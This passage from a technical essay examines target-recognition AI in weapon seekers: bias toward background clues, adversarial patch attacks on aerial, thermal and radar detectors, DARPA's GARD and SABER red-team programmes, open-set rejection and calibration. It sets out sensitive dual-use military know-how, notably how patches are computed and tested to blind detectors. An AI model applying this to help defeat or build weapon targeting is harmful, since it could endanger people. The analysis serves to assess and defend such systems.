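A frequently repeated military example also involves a change of angle. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence and surveillance officer on the US Air Force staff, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his remarks. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second sensor's data.

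Simpson said the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", so the 90% in the headline was neither a measured accuracy nor an Air Force estimate. He said the errors came from training on the wrong data, but the second test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so his account doesn't show which change caused them. He gave no number of images, no false-alarm rate and no score for the first test, and he didn't say whether the program used a neural network. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored roughly 25% "in real conditions", a detail that does not appear in Defense One's report. Simpson's account is a named official's summary of one test, and the size of the drop can't be used to estimate how other systems would perform.

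There is even less evidence for the story of the network that learned to recognise the weather. In the usual version, an army trains a network to spot tanks among trees. The network does perfectly on photographs that the researchers had set aside, but fails in the field. The photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise clouds. The army, the decade and the misleading clue differ between versions.

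People usually tell this story without identifying a team, a report or a set of photographs that anyone could examine. Nobody can then check whether the test took place, or whether the network failed because of the weather rather than a different camera or a greater distance. The MSTAR experiments make the story believable but don't confirm it, and it adds no evidence to theirs. Belloni and colleagues and Li and colleagues both cite a better example from ordinary photographs, a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Researchers had that network and its biased photographs, so they could examine which parts of the pictures it used.

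### Remedies and their measured gains

The simplest remedy is to remove the background before training. A less drastic one is to alter the training images, for instance by shifting the vehicle or adding noise, so that accidental clues become less reliable.

| Remedy | Test | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only a square around the vehicle (ConvNeXt) | New scenes in ATRNet-STAR | 22.8% | 30.8% | Shaya |
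| Keep only a square around the vehicle (SARATR-X) | New scenes in ATRNet-STAR | 16.8% | 26.1% | Shaya |
| Cut the vehicle out along its outline | Standard MSTAR test | 97.6% | 97.2% | Heiligers and Huizing |
| Add shifted copies | Standard MSTAR test | 95.5% | 98.2% | Belloni and colleagues |
| Add shifted and noisy copies | Scale models with new turret positions and backgrounds | 78.5% | 92.5% | Belloni and colleagues |

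Removing the background barely lowers performance on the standard test and improves it on new terrain, though performance there is still poor. In Shaya's experiment, the square's position came from hand-drawn labels. A seeker would have to find the vehicle on its own, and any error in locating it would reduce the gain.

The 14-point gain in the bottom row is the largest, but it comes from three types of model vehicle in a laboratory. Belloni and colleagues also examined which parts of the MSTAR images the two networks relied on. The network trained with shifted copies relied more on distinctive parts such as turrets, while the other relied more on the background for several vehicles.

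Li and colleagues tried to remove one particular clue, the contrast between vehicle and ground. They measured it in decibels:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(average brightness of the vehicle / average brightness of the clutter)

In MSTAR, the signal-to-clutter ratio varies with vehicle type in a similar way in the training and test images, so a network can use it to help identify the vehicle. Li and colleagues drew a new ratio at random for each image, between 11 and 14 decibels, and adjusted the clutter's brightness to match. If an image had a ratio of 8 decibels and the draw gave 12, they multiplied the clutter's brightness by 10^((8 − 12)/20), or about 0.63. Networks then relied less on the clutter, but those with many weights continued to use it because changing the brightness had left its texture intact.

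Peng and colleagues trained a network on vehicles in varied clutter and penalised it when its internal features for the same vehicle changed with the clutter. They did not specify which clues the network should use. Shaya proposes pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds or penalising attention to areas outside the vehicle, but leaves both for later work.

In the *ATRNet-STAR* comparison, HDANet, which also learns to outline the vehicle during training, scored highest on new scenes, at 33.6%. The next two networks, which use the phase of the radar echo (the position of the returning wave in its cycle) as well as its strength, scored 29.7% and 26.1%. When trained at a depression angle of 15 degrees and tested at steeper angles, all three did worse than ConvNeXt, which scored 43.1% against HDANet's 32.9%. *ATRNet-STAR* reports finding no good method for handling changes of scene and angle.

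## Experiments with adversarial patches

An opponent can deliberately cause errors like those that woods and factories caused in ATRNet-STAR by using an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to make a classifier or detector err when it is in view. The coordinated pixel changes that Goodfellow and colleagues used were faint and covered the whole image. A patch changes only one small area, as strongly as necessary, so someone can print it and put it on a real object.

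### How a patch attack works

Researchers compute a patch much as they train a network, except that they keep the weights fixed and adjust the pattern to lower the network's score for the object beneath it. They repeat this over many pictures so that the pattern also works on objects outside that set. Many patches are designed to lower the objectness score, a detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a region is to contain any object. If the score falls below the threshold, the detector reports nothing there. Other patches are designed to produce a wrong label. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) cites a team that made a classifier label a military ship as civilian.

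In a digital attack, researchers edit the image file itself. An enemy could do that to a seeker only by getting into its electronics. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues regard digital attacks mainly as a way to produce training examples. In a physical attack, the pattern is an object in the scene, so its appearance to the camera varies with the light and the viewing angle. Du and colleagues cite early experiments in which patterns became less effective after researchers printed and photographed them.

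Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each change to the pattern affects the score. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and must either probe the network from outside or develop patterns on a substitute and hope they also work on the real one. Du and colleagues assume a white-box attacker because a detector may come from public software, an enemy may get hold of a copy and analyse it, and this is the worst case for the defender. An unexploded weapon could supply such a copy, unless its maker has protected the software well.

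### Aircraft and cars seen from above

Adhikari and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, digitally pasted patterns onto aircraft in satellite and other overhead images and tested them against YOLOv2, a fast general-purpose detector. They treated whatever YOLOv2 found in the unaltered images as correct, so its average precision, a single score that combines precision at every level of recall, started at 100%. The large pattern took up about 4% of the box around an aircraft, and the small one about 1%. They also tried random patterns of the same size for comparison.

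| Pattern | Average precision with a random pattern | Average precision with the computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The small pattern is the clearest evidence of a learned weakness. Covering 1% of the box with random colours did very little, so the computed pattern accounts for the further loss of 56 points. Random colours would also have caused about half of the loss seen with the large pattern. A less colourful version of the small pattern, which people would find harder to notice, had much less effect.

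Adhikari and colleagues found that a single adversarial patch worked on different types of aircraft, whichever way they faced. All their images were taken from above, and they did not vary the distance or print the patches, though they expected a printed patch to have a similar effect.

Du and colleagues printed adversarial patterns and laid them on the roofs of three cars, or on the ground around them. They filmed a street from a building at a height of 40 metres and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The detector was YOLOv3, retrained on overhead pictures of cars. Its average objectness score for a car fell by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car, the light and the place, though their summary gives the range as 25% to 85%. The roof pattern on the white car, parked in the sun, cut the score by just over 70% in the street but by only 25% in the car park. Since the height, the surroundings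 and the pattern all differed between the two places, the results don't show how much of the difference was due to distance.

A lower score makes a detector miss a car only if it falls below the detection threshold. In one example, the score fell from 0.914 to 0.288. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss that car, but one with a threshold of 0.25 would still report it, along with more false alarms.

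Ground patterns worked better than roof patterns in digital tests but worse on a real street. In sunlight, the ground pattern cut the white car's score by 25%, about a third of the roof pattern's reduction.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who had the detector's weights and computed each pattern from photographs of the same street or car park, taken from the same height as the later videos. They didn't film a printed random pattern as a control, so part of the measured fall in scores may come simply from covering the roof. In the digital version of the car park test, a random pattern cut scores by 51%, about as much as the printed computed pattern did on the grey car (49%) and twice as much as it did on the white one.

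*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) supplements the street experiment with digital tests. An adversarial roof pattern lowered the detector's average precision from 56% to 6%, and a random pattern lowered it to 20%. Under simulated rain, snow, fog and lighting changes, precision was 34% without a patch and 7% with one. The paper's physical results have exactly the same figures as those of Du and colleagues, so they are not independent confirmation.

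None of these experiments reproduces the view from a seeker as it flies towards its target, and a camera at a fixed height of 40 or 60 metres can't show whether a pattern would work throughout the approach. A pattern that is 100 pixels wide from 60 metres is 3 pixels wide from 2 kilometres through the same lens, so its details are lost at long range. By the time the camera can resolve them, a visual tracker may already be following the vehicle, which it can do without a class label. Printed patterns could in principle work against trackers too, since Woo and Lee cite work that extends them to software for following several objects at once.

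### Thermal cameras and radar

A thermal camera records the heat radiation that objects emit, so printed colours matter less and an attacker has to change how warm parts of the object appear. *AdvDyn* (2026), which proposes a patch that adapts to its environment, reports that methods for visible light do not transfer directly, because the sharp edges in a thermal pattern blur and its temperature drifts. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) adds that existing methods can require a new calculation for each use, and that none fully combines a pattern for all targets with resistance to bending and movement.

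Much of this research tries to hide people from pedestrian detectors and reveals little about tanks or ships. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes earlier designs that worked from several angles, and one that attacked visible-light and thermal detectors at the same time. Using two sensors is therefore not a complete defence. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) claims better results than its predecessors in both digital and physical tests. It also criticises earlier studies for inconsistent evaluation and proposes common measures. Until other teams adopt such measures, the designs will be difficult to compare, because a higher success rate in one paper may reflect only an easier distance or threshold.

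Radar attacks are further from battlefield use. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) slightly warps MSTAR images and reports that this fools networks more often than competing methods and is harder to notice. It works partly by altering the background, so it exploits the reliance on clutter that Belloni's and Li's teams measured. But it warps the finished image, which an enemy on the ground cannot access.

*SAIPAS* (2025) comes closer by simulating a physical change in the scene and the resulting radar image. The fooling rate (usually the share of images whose label an attack changes) was 99.2% when the attacker knew every direction from which the radar would look, and 37.0% when the attacker computed the change from views 90 degrees apart. Like the designer of a template library, the attacker must therefore prepare for every angle from which a vehicle may appear. The study was entirely simulated, and it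 leaves better attacks on unknown networks to future work.

### Whether one pattern fools many weapons

The evidence on transfer between networks is mixed. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which patterns computed for YOLOv2 did poorly against both Faster R-CNN, which has a different design, and YOLOv3, the successor to YOLOv2. Adhikari and colleagues cite experiments in which patterns computed to hide people from YOLO also fooled Faster R-CNN. Computing a pattern against several detectors at once helped it to work on others. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports good transfer between aerial detectors for patterns that surround a target without covering it. The YOLO networks and Faster R-CNN are public, and researchers often train them on the same public pictures. A military network trained on secret data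 may have less in common with them.

An adversarial patch doesn't need to work on more than one model if all the weapons use the same one. Suppose four drones attack a truck and each has a 50% chance of missing. If the misses are independent, all four miss in about 6% of attacks. If a pattern on the truck causes the misses, and the drones run identical software and approach from similar angles, they tend to miss together, in up to half of attacks. Sending more drones then helps much less. Template-matching weapons that share one template library also share its weaknesses, so the risk comes from identical software and not only from learning. Designers can reduce this risk by giving weapons different networks or sensors, but then they have more versions to test.

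### Defences and their price

One defence is to train on altered images. This greatly reduced the errors in Goodfellow's experiment with digits, but it requires designers to anticipate the attack. Other methods look for areas of an image with unusually strong edges or an unusual amount of detail, then smooth or mask them. Adhikari and colleagues describe two such methods, as well as defences with mathematical guarantees, but most of this work protects classifiers, and they expect detectors to be harder to defend. They were developing a tool that marks suspected patches for an operator to judge, which would not work for a seeker without a data link to an operator.

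Masking lowers accuracy whenever it removes part of a real target, and any extra processing takes up some of the seeker's limited time. Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how common patches are. In a hypothetical example, a detector finds 90% of ordinary targets and 10% of patched ones, and a defence changes these figures to 85% and 60%. The defence increases the total number of targets found only if more than one in eleven carries a patch.

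GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sought defences against whole classes of attack. DARPA's *GARD* explains that defences tended to work only against particular attacks and that tests often relied on simplistic measures. The programme produced APRICOT, a data set for studying physical patches, and Armory, a virtual testbed. Researchers can change an attack scenario in Armory and check whether a defence still works (DARPA, 2021). The programme also extended the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began outside GARD.

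GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. According to DefenseScoop (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and noise patterns, and had passed some tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DARPA's summary of GARD lists the tools but gives no figures for how much a defence reduces accuracy or adds computing time, which makes Turek's claim hard to assess.

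### SABER and tests in the field

DARPA's newer programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to form a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and let it attack working military systems. According to the programme's web page, *SABER*, such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The programme manager, Bastian (2025), adds in a presentation to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, that most academic work leaves out both attacks that someone could physically carry out and the system around the model.

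The plan consists of two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that steers itself. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. It may combine patches with hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the effect falls on the AI. Bastian scores the red team by

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. If a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and manages 8 km/h under attack, P is 0.4. With a T of 0.5, a C of 0.6 and equal weights, R is 2. The goal is to raise R by 40% by the end of an exercise, which would be 2.8 in this example.

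Including time and cost improves on studies that report only how far a score fell. But because R combines everything, readers couldn't tell from a high value whether a patch or a jammer caused the damage. The strike missions come closest to a test of a seeker.

DARPA has awarded contracts, but no results appear to be public yet. BAE Systems received one worth $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract to lead work on physical attacks and take part in field tests, so the programme will probably continue into 2028.

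### Nets, decoys and patches

Adhikari and colleagues present patches as a more practical way than nets to camouflage large equipment. A net big enough for an aircraft is awkward to use and may still leave a recognisable outline, whereas a patch covers only a small area. Each of their patterns took about 30 hours to compute on one graphics card. Finding out which detector the enemy uses is likely to be much harder than computing a pattern. The comparison below is general, and particular nets, decoys and patches may differ.

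| | Net | Decoy | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its user has to know | The type of sensor | The features that the seeker accepts | The detector's weights, or a similar detector |
| Effect on a human observer | Can hide the object | Can fool a person too | Rarely hides anything, and may attract attention |
| After the enemy updates its software | Usually still works | Works if the same features still count | May stop working |

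Decoys also fool older seekers, so a patch may be another form of deception rather than a new weakness. Kunertova (2026) writes in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, that military AI "does not generate new vulnerabilities in kind", though it leaves more room for human error.

A small patch can disturb a template matcher. Suppose a vehicle matches the template with a score of r = 0.9, and someone adds a plain patch that covers 1% of the window and is five standard deviations brighter than the average. The patch adds variation that matches nothing in the template, so r falls to about 0.8. An engineer can calculate this drop beforehand and set the threshold accordingly. Nobody could have calculated from the design of YOLOv2 that one pattern covering 1% of the box would cut average precision to 37.8%, while a random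 one left it at 94.0%. Finding the pattern took an optimisation run on the network itself.

The computed patch is therefore new in that it needn't imitate or hide any feature of the target that an engineer would recognise. It remains unclear whether this makes deep learning more vulnerable than the older methods. Neither Adhikari's nor Du's team tested the same patterns on a template matcher, and an attacker in the field may lack the network's weights and can't choose the viewing distance or angle.

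### Striped trucks in Ukraine

No public account appears to document a computed patch defeating a seeker in combat. The nearest case is the paint on Russian supply trucks in 2026. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes black-and-white stripes, and later swirls, that experts believe are meant to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. The report does not indicate that anyone computed these patterns against a particular network. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas at Austin, explains the possible effect as a distribution shift, since the trucks no longer look like the training images. He expects each design to work only briefly before the other side retrains its classifier and the painters change the pattern again.

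Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* cites analysts who say the paint may hardly affect thermal cameras and makes the trucks easier for people to spot. The added visibility matters because a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strikes. He wouldn't discuss how the drones respond to the paint, and neither side has published hit rates for painted and unpainted trucks.

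Even complete records might not settle the matter. In the First World War, the British navy painted ships with similar "dazzle" patterns to mislead submarine crews. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) reports Admiralty figures from 1918 showing that submarines attacked dazzle ships on 1.47% of sailings and plain ships on 1.12%. Of the ships that torpedoes hit, 43% of the dazzle ships sank, compared with 54% of the plain ones. If attacks on both groups were equally likely to hit, the two groups sank at nearly the same rate per sailing. American figures look better for dazzle, with 18 camouflaged merchant ships sunk compared with 78 others, but they don't include the number of sailings in each group.

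## Tests of unfamiliar objects and stated confidence

A classifier that misidentifies a truck because of its striped paint can learn the new paint, but a seeker also meets objects whose types were never on its list, such as a tractor or an ambulance. The correct answer for them is "none of these". Researchers call the task of recognising known types while rejecting types never seen in training open-set recognition.

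### Why a fixed list produces confident answers

Suppose a network trained on tanks, trucks and buses gives a tractor a score of 2 for tank and −1 for each of the other two. The tank score is half the 4 that a real tank received in the earlier softmax example, but softmax uses only the differences between scores. Since e² is 7.39 and e⁻¹ is 0.37, the network classifies the tractor as a tank with a confidence of 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37 + 0.37), or 91%, close to the real tank's 94%.

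Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because every training picture shows a type on the list. The network learns boundaries that assign every possible picture to one of those types, including pictures of tractors. Safaei and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that such boundaries are a poor way to detect unknown objects.

Confidence can rise as an object becomes less familiar. If all the internal features (the numbers that the earlier layers pass to the last one) double, and the last layer adds no constants, the scores become 4, −2 and −2. The tank's share rises to 99.5%, although the object is now further from anything in the training set.

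Designers can train the network on an extra category of "other" objects, as Sandia did with natural clutter. But the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out that unknown objects vary so widely that no collection of "other" pictures can cover them all.

### When a template threshold fails

A template matcher can reject an unfamiliar object more easily than a deep-learning classifier can. If a tractor's correlation with its best-matching template is r = 0.3 and the threshold is 0.6, the seeker rejects it.

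The threshold fails when an unfamiliar object matches a stored template more closely than a real target does. An armoured ambulance on the same chassis as a troop carrier might score 0.8 against the carrier's template, while a real carrier under branches scores 0.55, so no threshold can accept the carrier and reject the ambulance. A strict threshold also loses real targets, as when Richards's pattern matcher left nearly half the images of its known vehicles unlabelled.

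An engineer can look for a template matcher's false matches in advance by comparing its templates with pictures of ambulances and tractors. She learns less about objects she didn't think of when she tests a neural network on the same pictures, because a network can mistake an object for a target it doesn't resemble.

### Distance from known examples

The open-set methods below leave the trained network largely unchanged and add a test of whether an object looks familiar. In the simplest test, designers run the training images through the network, record the features just before the last layer, and average them for each type of object. The program then rejects a new object if its features are farther than a set limit from the nearest average.

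Suppose there are two features, the average tank lies at (4, 0), the average truck lies at (0, 4), and nearly all training tanks are within 2 units of their average. An object at (9, 1) is on the tank side of any sensible boundary, so softmax would label it a tank with high confidence. Its distance from the average tank is √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1 units, so the distance test rejects it.

The Mahalanobis distance refines this by accounting for how much each feature normally varies. If tanks vary by 3 units in the first feature and by 0.5 in the second, then (7, 0) is an ordinary tank and (4, 2) is a strange one, even though (4, 2) is closer to the average. Another version measures the distance to the nearest training images instead of to an average.

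All these versions depend on features the network learned for separating the known types. If training did not reward it for detecting a red cross or a missing turret, an ambulance's features may fall among those of troop carriers.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, turned distance into a probability. Their method, OpenMax, works as follows:

1. Compute a centre for each type from the training images.
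2. Take the training images furthest from their own centre and fit a Weibull curve to their distances. Statisticians use this curve to describe extreme values.
3. For a new object, read from the curve how likely it is that its distance is too large for the type.
4. Move that fraction of the type's score to a new category, "unknown", and apply softmax to the longer list.

The tractor scores 2 for tank and −1 each for truck and bus. A simplified version of the correction changes only the top score. If the curve gives a 90% probability that the tractor is too far from the tanks, the tank score drops from 2 to 0.2 and the remaining 1.8 goes to "unknown". Softmax then gives 76% for unknown, 15% for tank and about 5% each for truck and bus.

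The designer has to decide how many extreme images to use in the second step. Bendale and Boult got their best results with 20. With larger numbers, the network rejected more unfamiliar images but also more images of known types.

### Energy scores

An energy score uses the information that softmax discards, which is the overall size of the scores. The formula is

E = −ln[e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)]

The real tank's scores of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.07, and the tractor's scores give −2.09. A system with a limit of −3 accepts the tank and rejects the tractor. *Face-trace* (2026) applies the same rule to fake portraits, attributing pictures with low energy to a known image generator and rejecting the rest as unknown.

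The energy test needs no stored features, so it suits a small processor. But it wrongly accepts the object with every feature doubled, because that object's scores of 4, −2 and −2 give an energy of −4.0, which is within the limit. The distance test might still catch that object.

### Results on radar images of vehicles

*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) reports how many unfamiliar vehicles each method rejected and how many known ones it kept, which are the figures a weapon designer would want. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on five of the ten MSTAR vehicle types and tested it on all ten. They tried plain OpenMax and methods that examine the differences between a new image's features and those of individual training images. Subtracting the features removes whatever the two images share, such as similar clutter.

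| Method and number of training images | Unfamiliar vehicles rejected | Known vehicles kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain OpenMax, 1,784 images | 96.0% | 62.3% |
| OpenMax on feature differences, 1,784 images | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Spread of feature differences, 1,784 images | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Spread of feature differences, 448 images | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Spread of feature differences, 90 images | 8.2% | 95.4% |
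| Spread of feature differences, 473 images, known and unknown types exchanged | 51.7% | 69.3% |

Plain OpenMax rejected nearly every unfamiliar vehicle but also more than a third of the known ones. With 90 training images, the last method accepted almost everything as known, a serious flaw for an army that has few pictures of enemy equipment. Swapping the known and held-out vehicle types cut the share of unfamiliar vehicles rejected from 81.6% to 51.7%, with about the same amount of training data. Results from one set of held-out types are therefore a poor guide to how a method will handle other unfamiliar vehicles.

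The problem also occurs outside deep networks. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) lists work on MSTAR that added rejection to support vector machines, which learn boundaries between types from examples but have no deep layers.

### Newer tests, and other sensors

Many recent studies report only AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar object as more suspicious than a randomly chosen known one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and below 50% the method more often rates the known object as more suspicious.

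In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested six large pretrained networks, each with a small classifier on top, on two sets of satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They held out each ship type in turn. The table gives the best result among the six networks.

| Held-out type and image set | Softmax confidence | Distance from the nearest type average |
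|---|---|---|
| Tankers, sharper images (about 1.5 m) | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| Fishing vessels, sharper images | 42.1% | 66.3% |
| Cargo ships, sharper images | 62.9% | 59.6% |
| Tankers, coarser images (about 20 m) | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| Fishing vessels, coarser images | 75.0% | 82.9% |
| Cargo ships, coarser images | 45.8% | 57.9% |

The distance method did better in four of the six tests, but neither method was reliable. A user who had to choose a network before seeing these results would probably have done worse. Accuracy on the known types did not predict how well unfamiliar types would be detected. With cargo ships held out of the sharper set, the best network classified 97% of the remaining ships correctly, but no method scored above 63% at spotting the cargo ships.

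Awais and colleagues also tested whether distance reveals confusion between known types, such as a tanker labelled as a cargo ship. Within a single image set, the AUROC was between 42% and 57%, close to chance. A seeker that uses distance to reject unfamiliar objects therefore still needs another way to detect these errors.

*JointHRRP-Net*, a 2026 study of recognition under jamming, works with data closer to what a radar seeker might use. It classifies range profiles, which record the strength of the echo at each distance along the beam instead of a full picture. With OpenMax added, the network accepted 99.75% of known targets and had an AUROC of 90.53%. Those two figures don't show how many unfamiliar targets it would have accepted at the same setting. With an AUROC of 90%, a threshold loose enough to accept nearly every known target can still accept many unknown ones.

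For infrared, Safaei and colleagues, working with the US Army Research Laboratory, used thermal and visible pictures of eight vehicle types at distances of 1 to 3 kilometres. They trained on five types, held out three, and repeated the test with different selections. Their method added a separate yes-or-no classifier for each type, so the scores no longer had to add up to 100%. On the thermal pictures it was right 86.4% of the time, counting "unknown" as the correct answer for a held-out type, compared with 81.4% for OpenMax and 78.1% for a softmax threshold. These figures combine failures to recognise known types with failures to flag held-out ones. The gains were smaller by AUROC, with 92.9% for their method, 90.8% for OpenMax and 92.0% for the softmax threshold.

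### Strange images that the network gets right

Rejection also has a drawback when the type is known but the image looks unusual. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. The team includes several researchers from the US Air Force's munitions research directorate and others from the Navy. They trained networks on simulated radar images of the ten MSTAR vehicles with heavy added noise, and set a nearest-neighbour distance limit that about 1% of such images would exceed. All the photographs of small objects and images of pure noise exceeded this limit.

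The limit flagged between 16% and 32% of real radar images of the ten vehicles as unfamiliar in the four networks that Rainey and colleagues examined closely, although the networks classified 52% to 78% of the flagged images correctly. The most accurate of the four labelled 1,173 of 1,345 images correctly. Discarding its flagged images would have removed 96 mistakes and 336 correct answers, raising accuracy from 87.2% on all the images to 91.7% on the remainder.

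At a steeper viewing angle of about 30 degrees, the limit flagged 82% to 96% of the images. The network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, at 81%, while another got only 26% right. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection can't replace measuring performance. Their networks differed only in their initial random weights, yet average accuracy on the steep images ranged from 10.5% to 95.6% across all 50.

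### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a seeker reports 100 detections at 90% confidence and 60 are correct, the gap is 30 percentage points. Taken literally, General Simpson's remark about a program that was "confident" at 90% and right perhaps 25% of the time implies a gap of 65 points.

To measure a whole classifier, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

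ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

ECE stands for expected calibration error, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose the same seeker also makes 300 detections at 60% confidence, of which 180 are right. That bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is (100 × 30 + 300 × 0) / 400, or 7.5 points. If the weapon attacks only above 80% confidence, the ECE understates the calibration error for attacks, because they all come from the bin with the 30-point gap.

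Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the deep networks of the time were usually overconfident, unlike a smaller network from the 1990s. Training helps to explain this, because once a network labels a training picture correctly, it can reduce its error further only by pushing the correct type's share towards 100%. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by one number, T, before softmax. Designers choose the T that makes the percentages fit best on labelled pictures kept out of training. This cut one network's calibration error on a set of small photographs from about 16.5% to 1.3%.

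With a T of 2, the real tank's scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and its confidence falls from 94% to 74%. The tractor's falls from 91% to 69%. Temperature scaling never changes which type scores highest, so it doesn't correct any label. The tractor is still labeled a tank, with nearly the same confidence as the real tank.

T is chosen to fit one set of pictures and may not suit others. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested several methods on data that they altered step by step, for example by blurring photographs. Calibration worsened as the change grew, and good calibration on the original data didn't ensure good calibration on the altered data. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks held up better than temperature scaling, but a seeker would have to run all the networks in flight.

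Later work is somewhat more favourable. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared many image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and found that some newer designs without convolutions were accurate and well calibrated, and that their calibration suffered less when the pictures changed. These studies mostly used ordinary photographs, so they are weak evidence about radar or thermal images of vehicles. Zhou and colleagues list the usual measures for radar target recognition in their survey, but include none for calibration or unknown types.

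Calibration can fail even when every picture looks familiar. In the earlier invented confusion matrix, 90 of the 104 tank reports (87%) were correct. On the road with 5 tanks and 500 buses, only 18% of the same classifier's tank reports would be correct, so a stated confidence of 87% would be far too high.

Training choices also affect a network's stated confidence. The MSTAR experiment on feature differences used label smoothing, which trains a network to give less confident outputs. With five vehicle types and the experiment's smoothing setting, the training target for the correct type was 68% instead of 100%, so a network that learned it perfectly would report 68% confidence even for vehicles it always recognised. Neither this confidence nor a template's r can be read as a probability until someone has compared it with results.

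### What a weapon can do with the number

Suppose a correct attack is worth B and a wrong one does harm H on the same scale. Attacking at confidence p pays off on average when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H, which means when

p > H / (H + B)

If a wrong attack is 9 times as bad as a correct one is good, the confidence threshold for attacking is 90%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. These thresholds are valid only if stated confidence matches the actual probability of being correct. With the 9-to-1 weighting, a user who attacks 100 targets detected at 90% confidence expects 10 wrong attacks and a net score of zero. If only 60 detections are correct, there are 40 wrong attacks and the score is 60 − 9 × 40 = −300.

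Below the threshold, the weapon needs something else to do:

| Response | What it needs | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and look again | Time, fuel and preferably a new angle | The target escapes or fires first |
| Hand the decision to a person | A working data link and someone with time to look | Delay, or no answer if the link fails |
| Abort | A safe place to crash, or a way to return | The weapon, and a target that survives |

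How much waiting helps depends on the weapon. A loitering drone can circle, but a missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches a target 3 kilometres away in ten seconds. A second look is also not fully independent of the first, because something in both pictures, such as churned mud, can cause the same mistake twice.

How strictly a seeker should reject unfamiliar objects also depends on the mix of vehicles in view. Based on two of the MSTAR results, on a road with 5 known targets and 500 unfamiliar vehicles, plain OpenMax would keep about 3 targets and accept 20 unfamiliar vehicles as known types. OpenMax on feature differences would keep 4 or 5 targets but accept 73 unfamiliar vehicles. In a column with 95 known targets and 5 unfamiliar vehicles, plain OpenMax would keep 59 targets and the feature-difference version 85, and each would accept less than one unfamiliar vehicle on average.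 The feature-difference version has the higher overall accuracy, 87% against 78%, and is the better choice for the column, but it is much worse for the road.

*OSAD* (2024), a study of aircraft in radar satellite images, varies the proportion of unknown types in its tests by combining 40 images of known types with 44, 70 or 80 images that contain unknown ones. A crew about to launch a weapon would have to estimate that proportion for the target area, and it may change before the weapon arrives.

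## The combat record of rule-based and template-matching weapons

Crews firing homing weapons have always had to guess what else was in the target area, and the older seekers were used in combat without anything like a laboratory's labelled test images. Their combat record should be examined as closely as the scores of learned classifiers. Official inquiries, where they exist, can show which rule or signature failed and whether engineers could trace the failure afterwards. Much of the other evidence comes from manufacturers, crews and press reports.

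### Tomahawk and scenes that change

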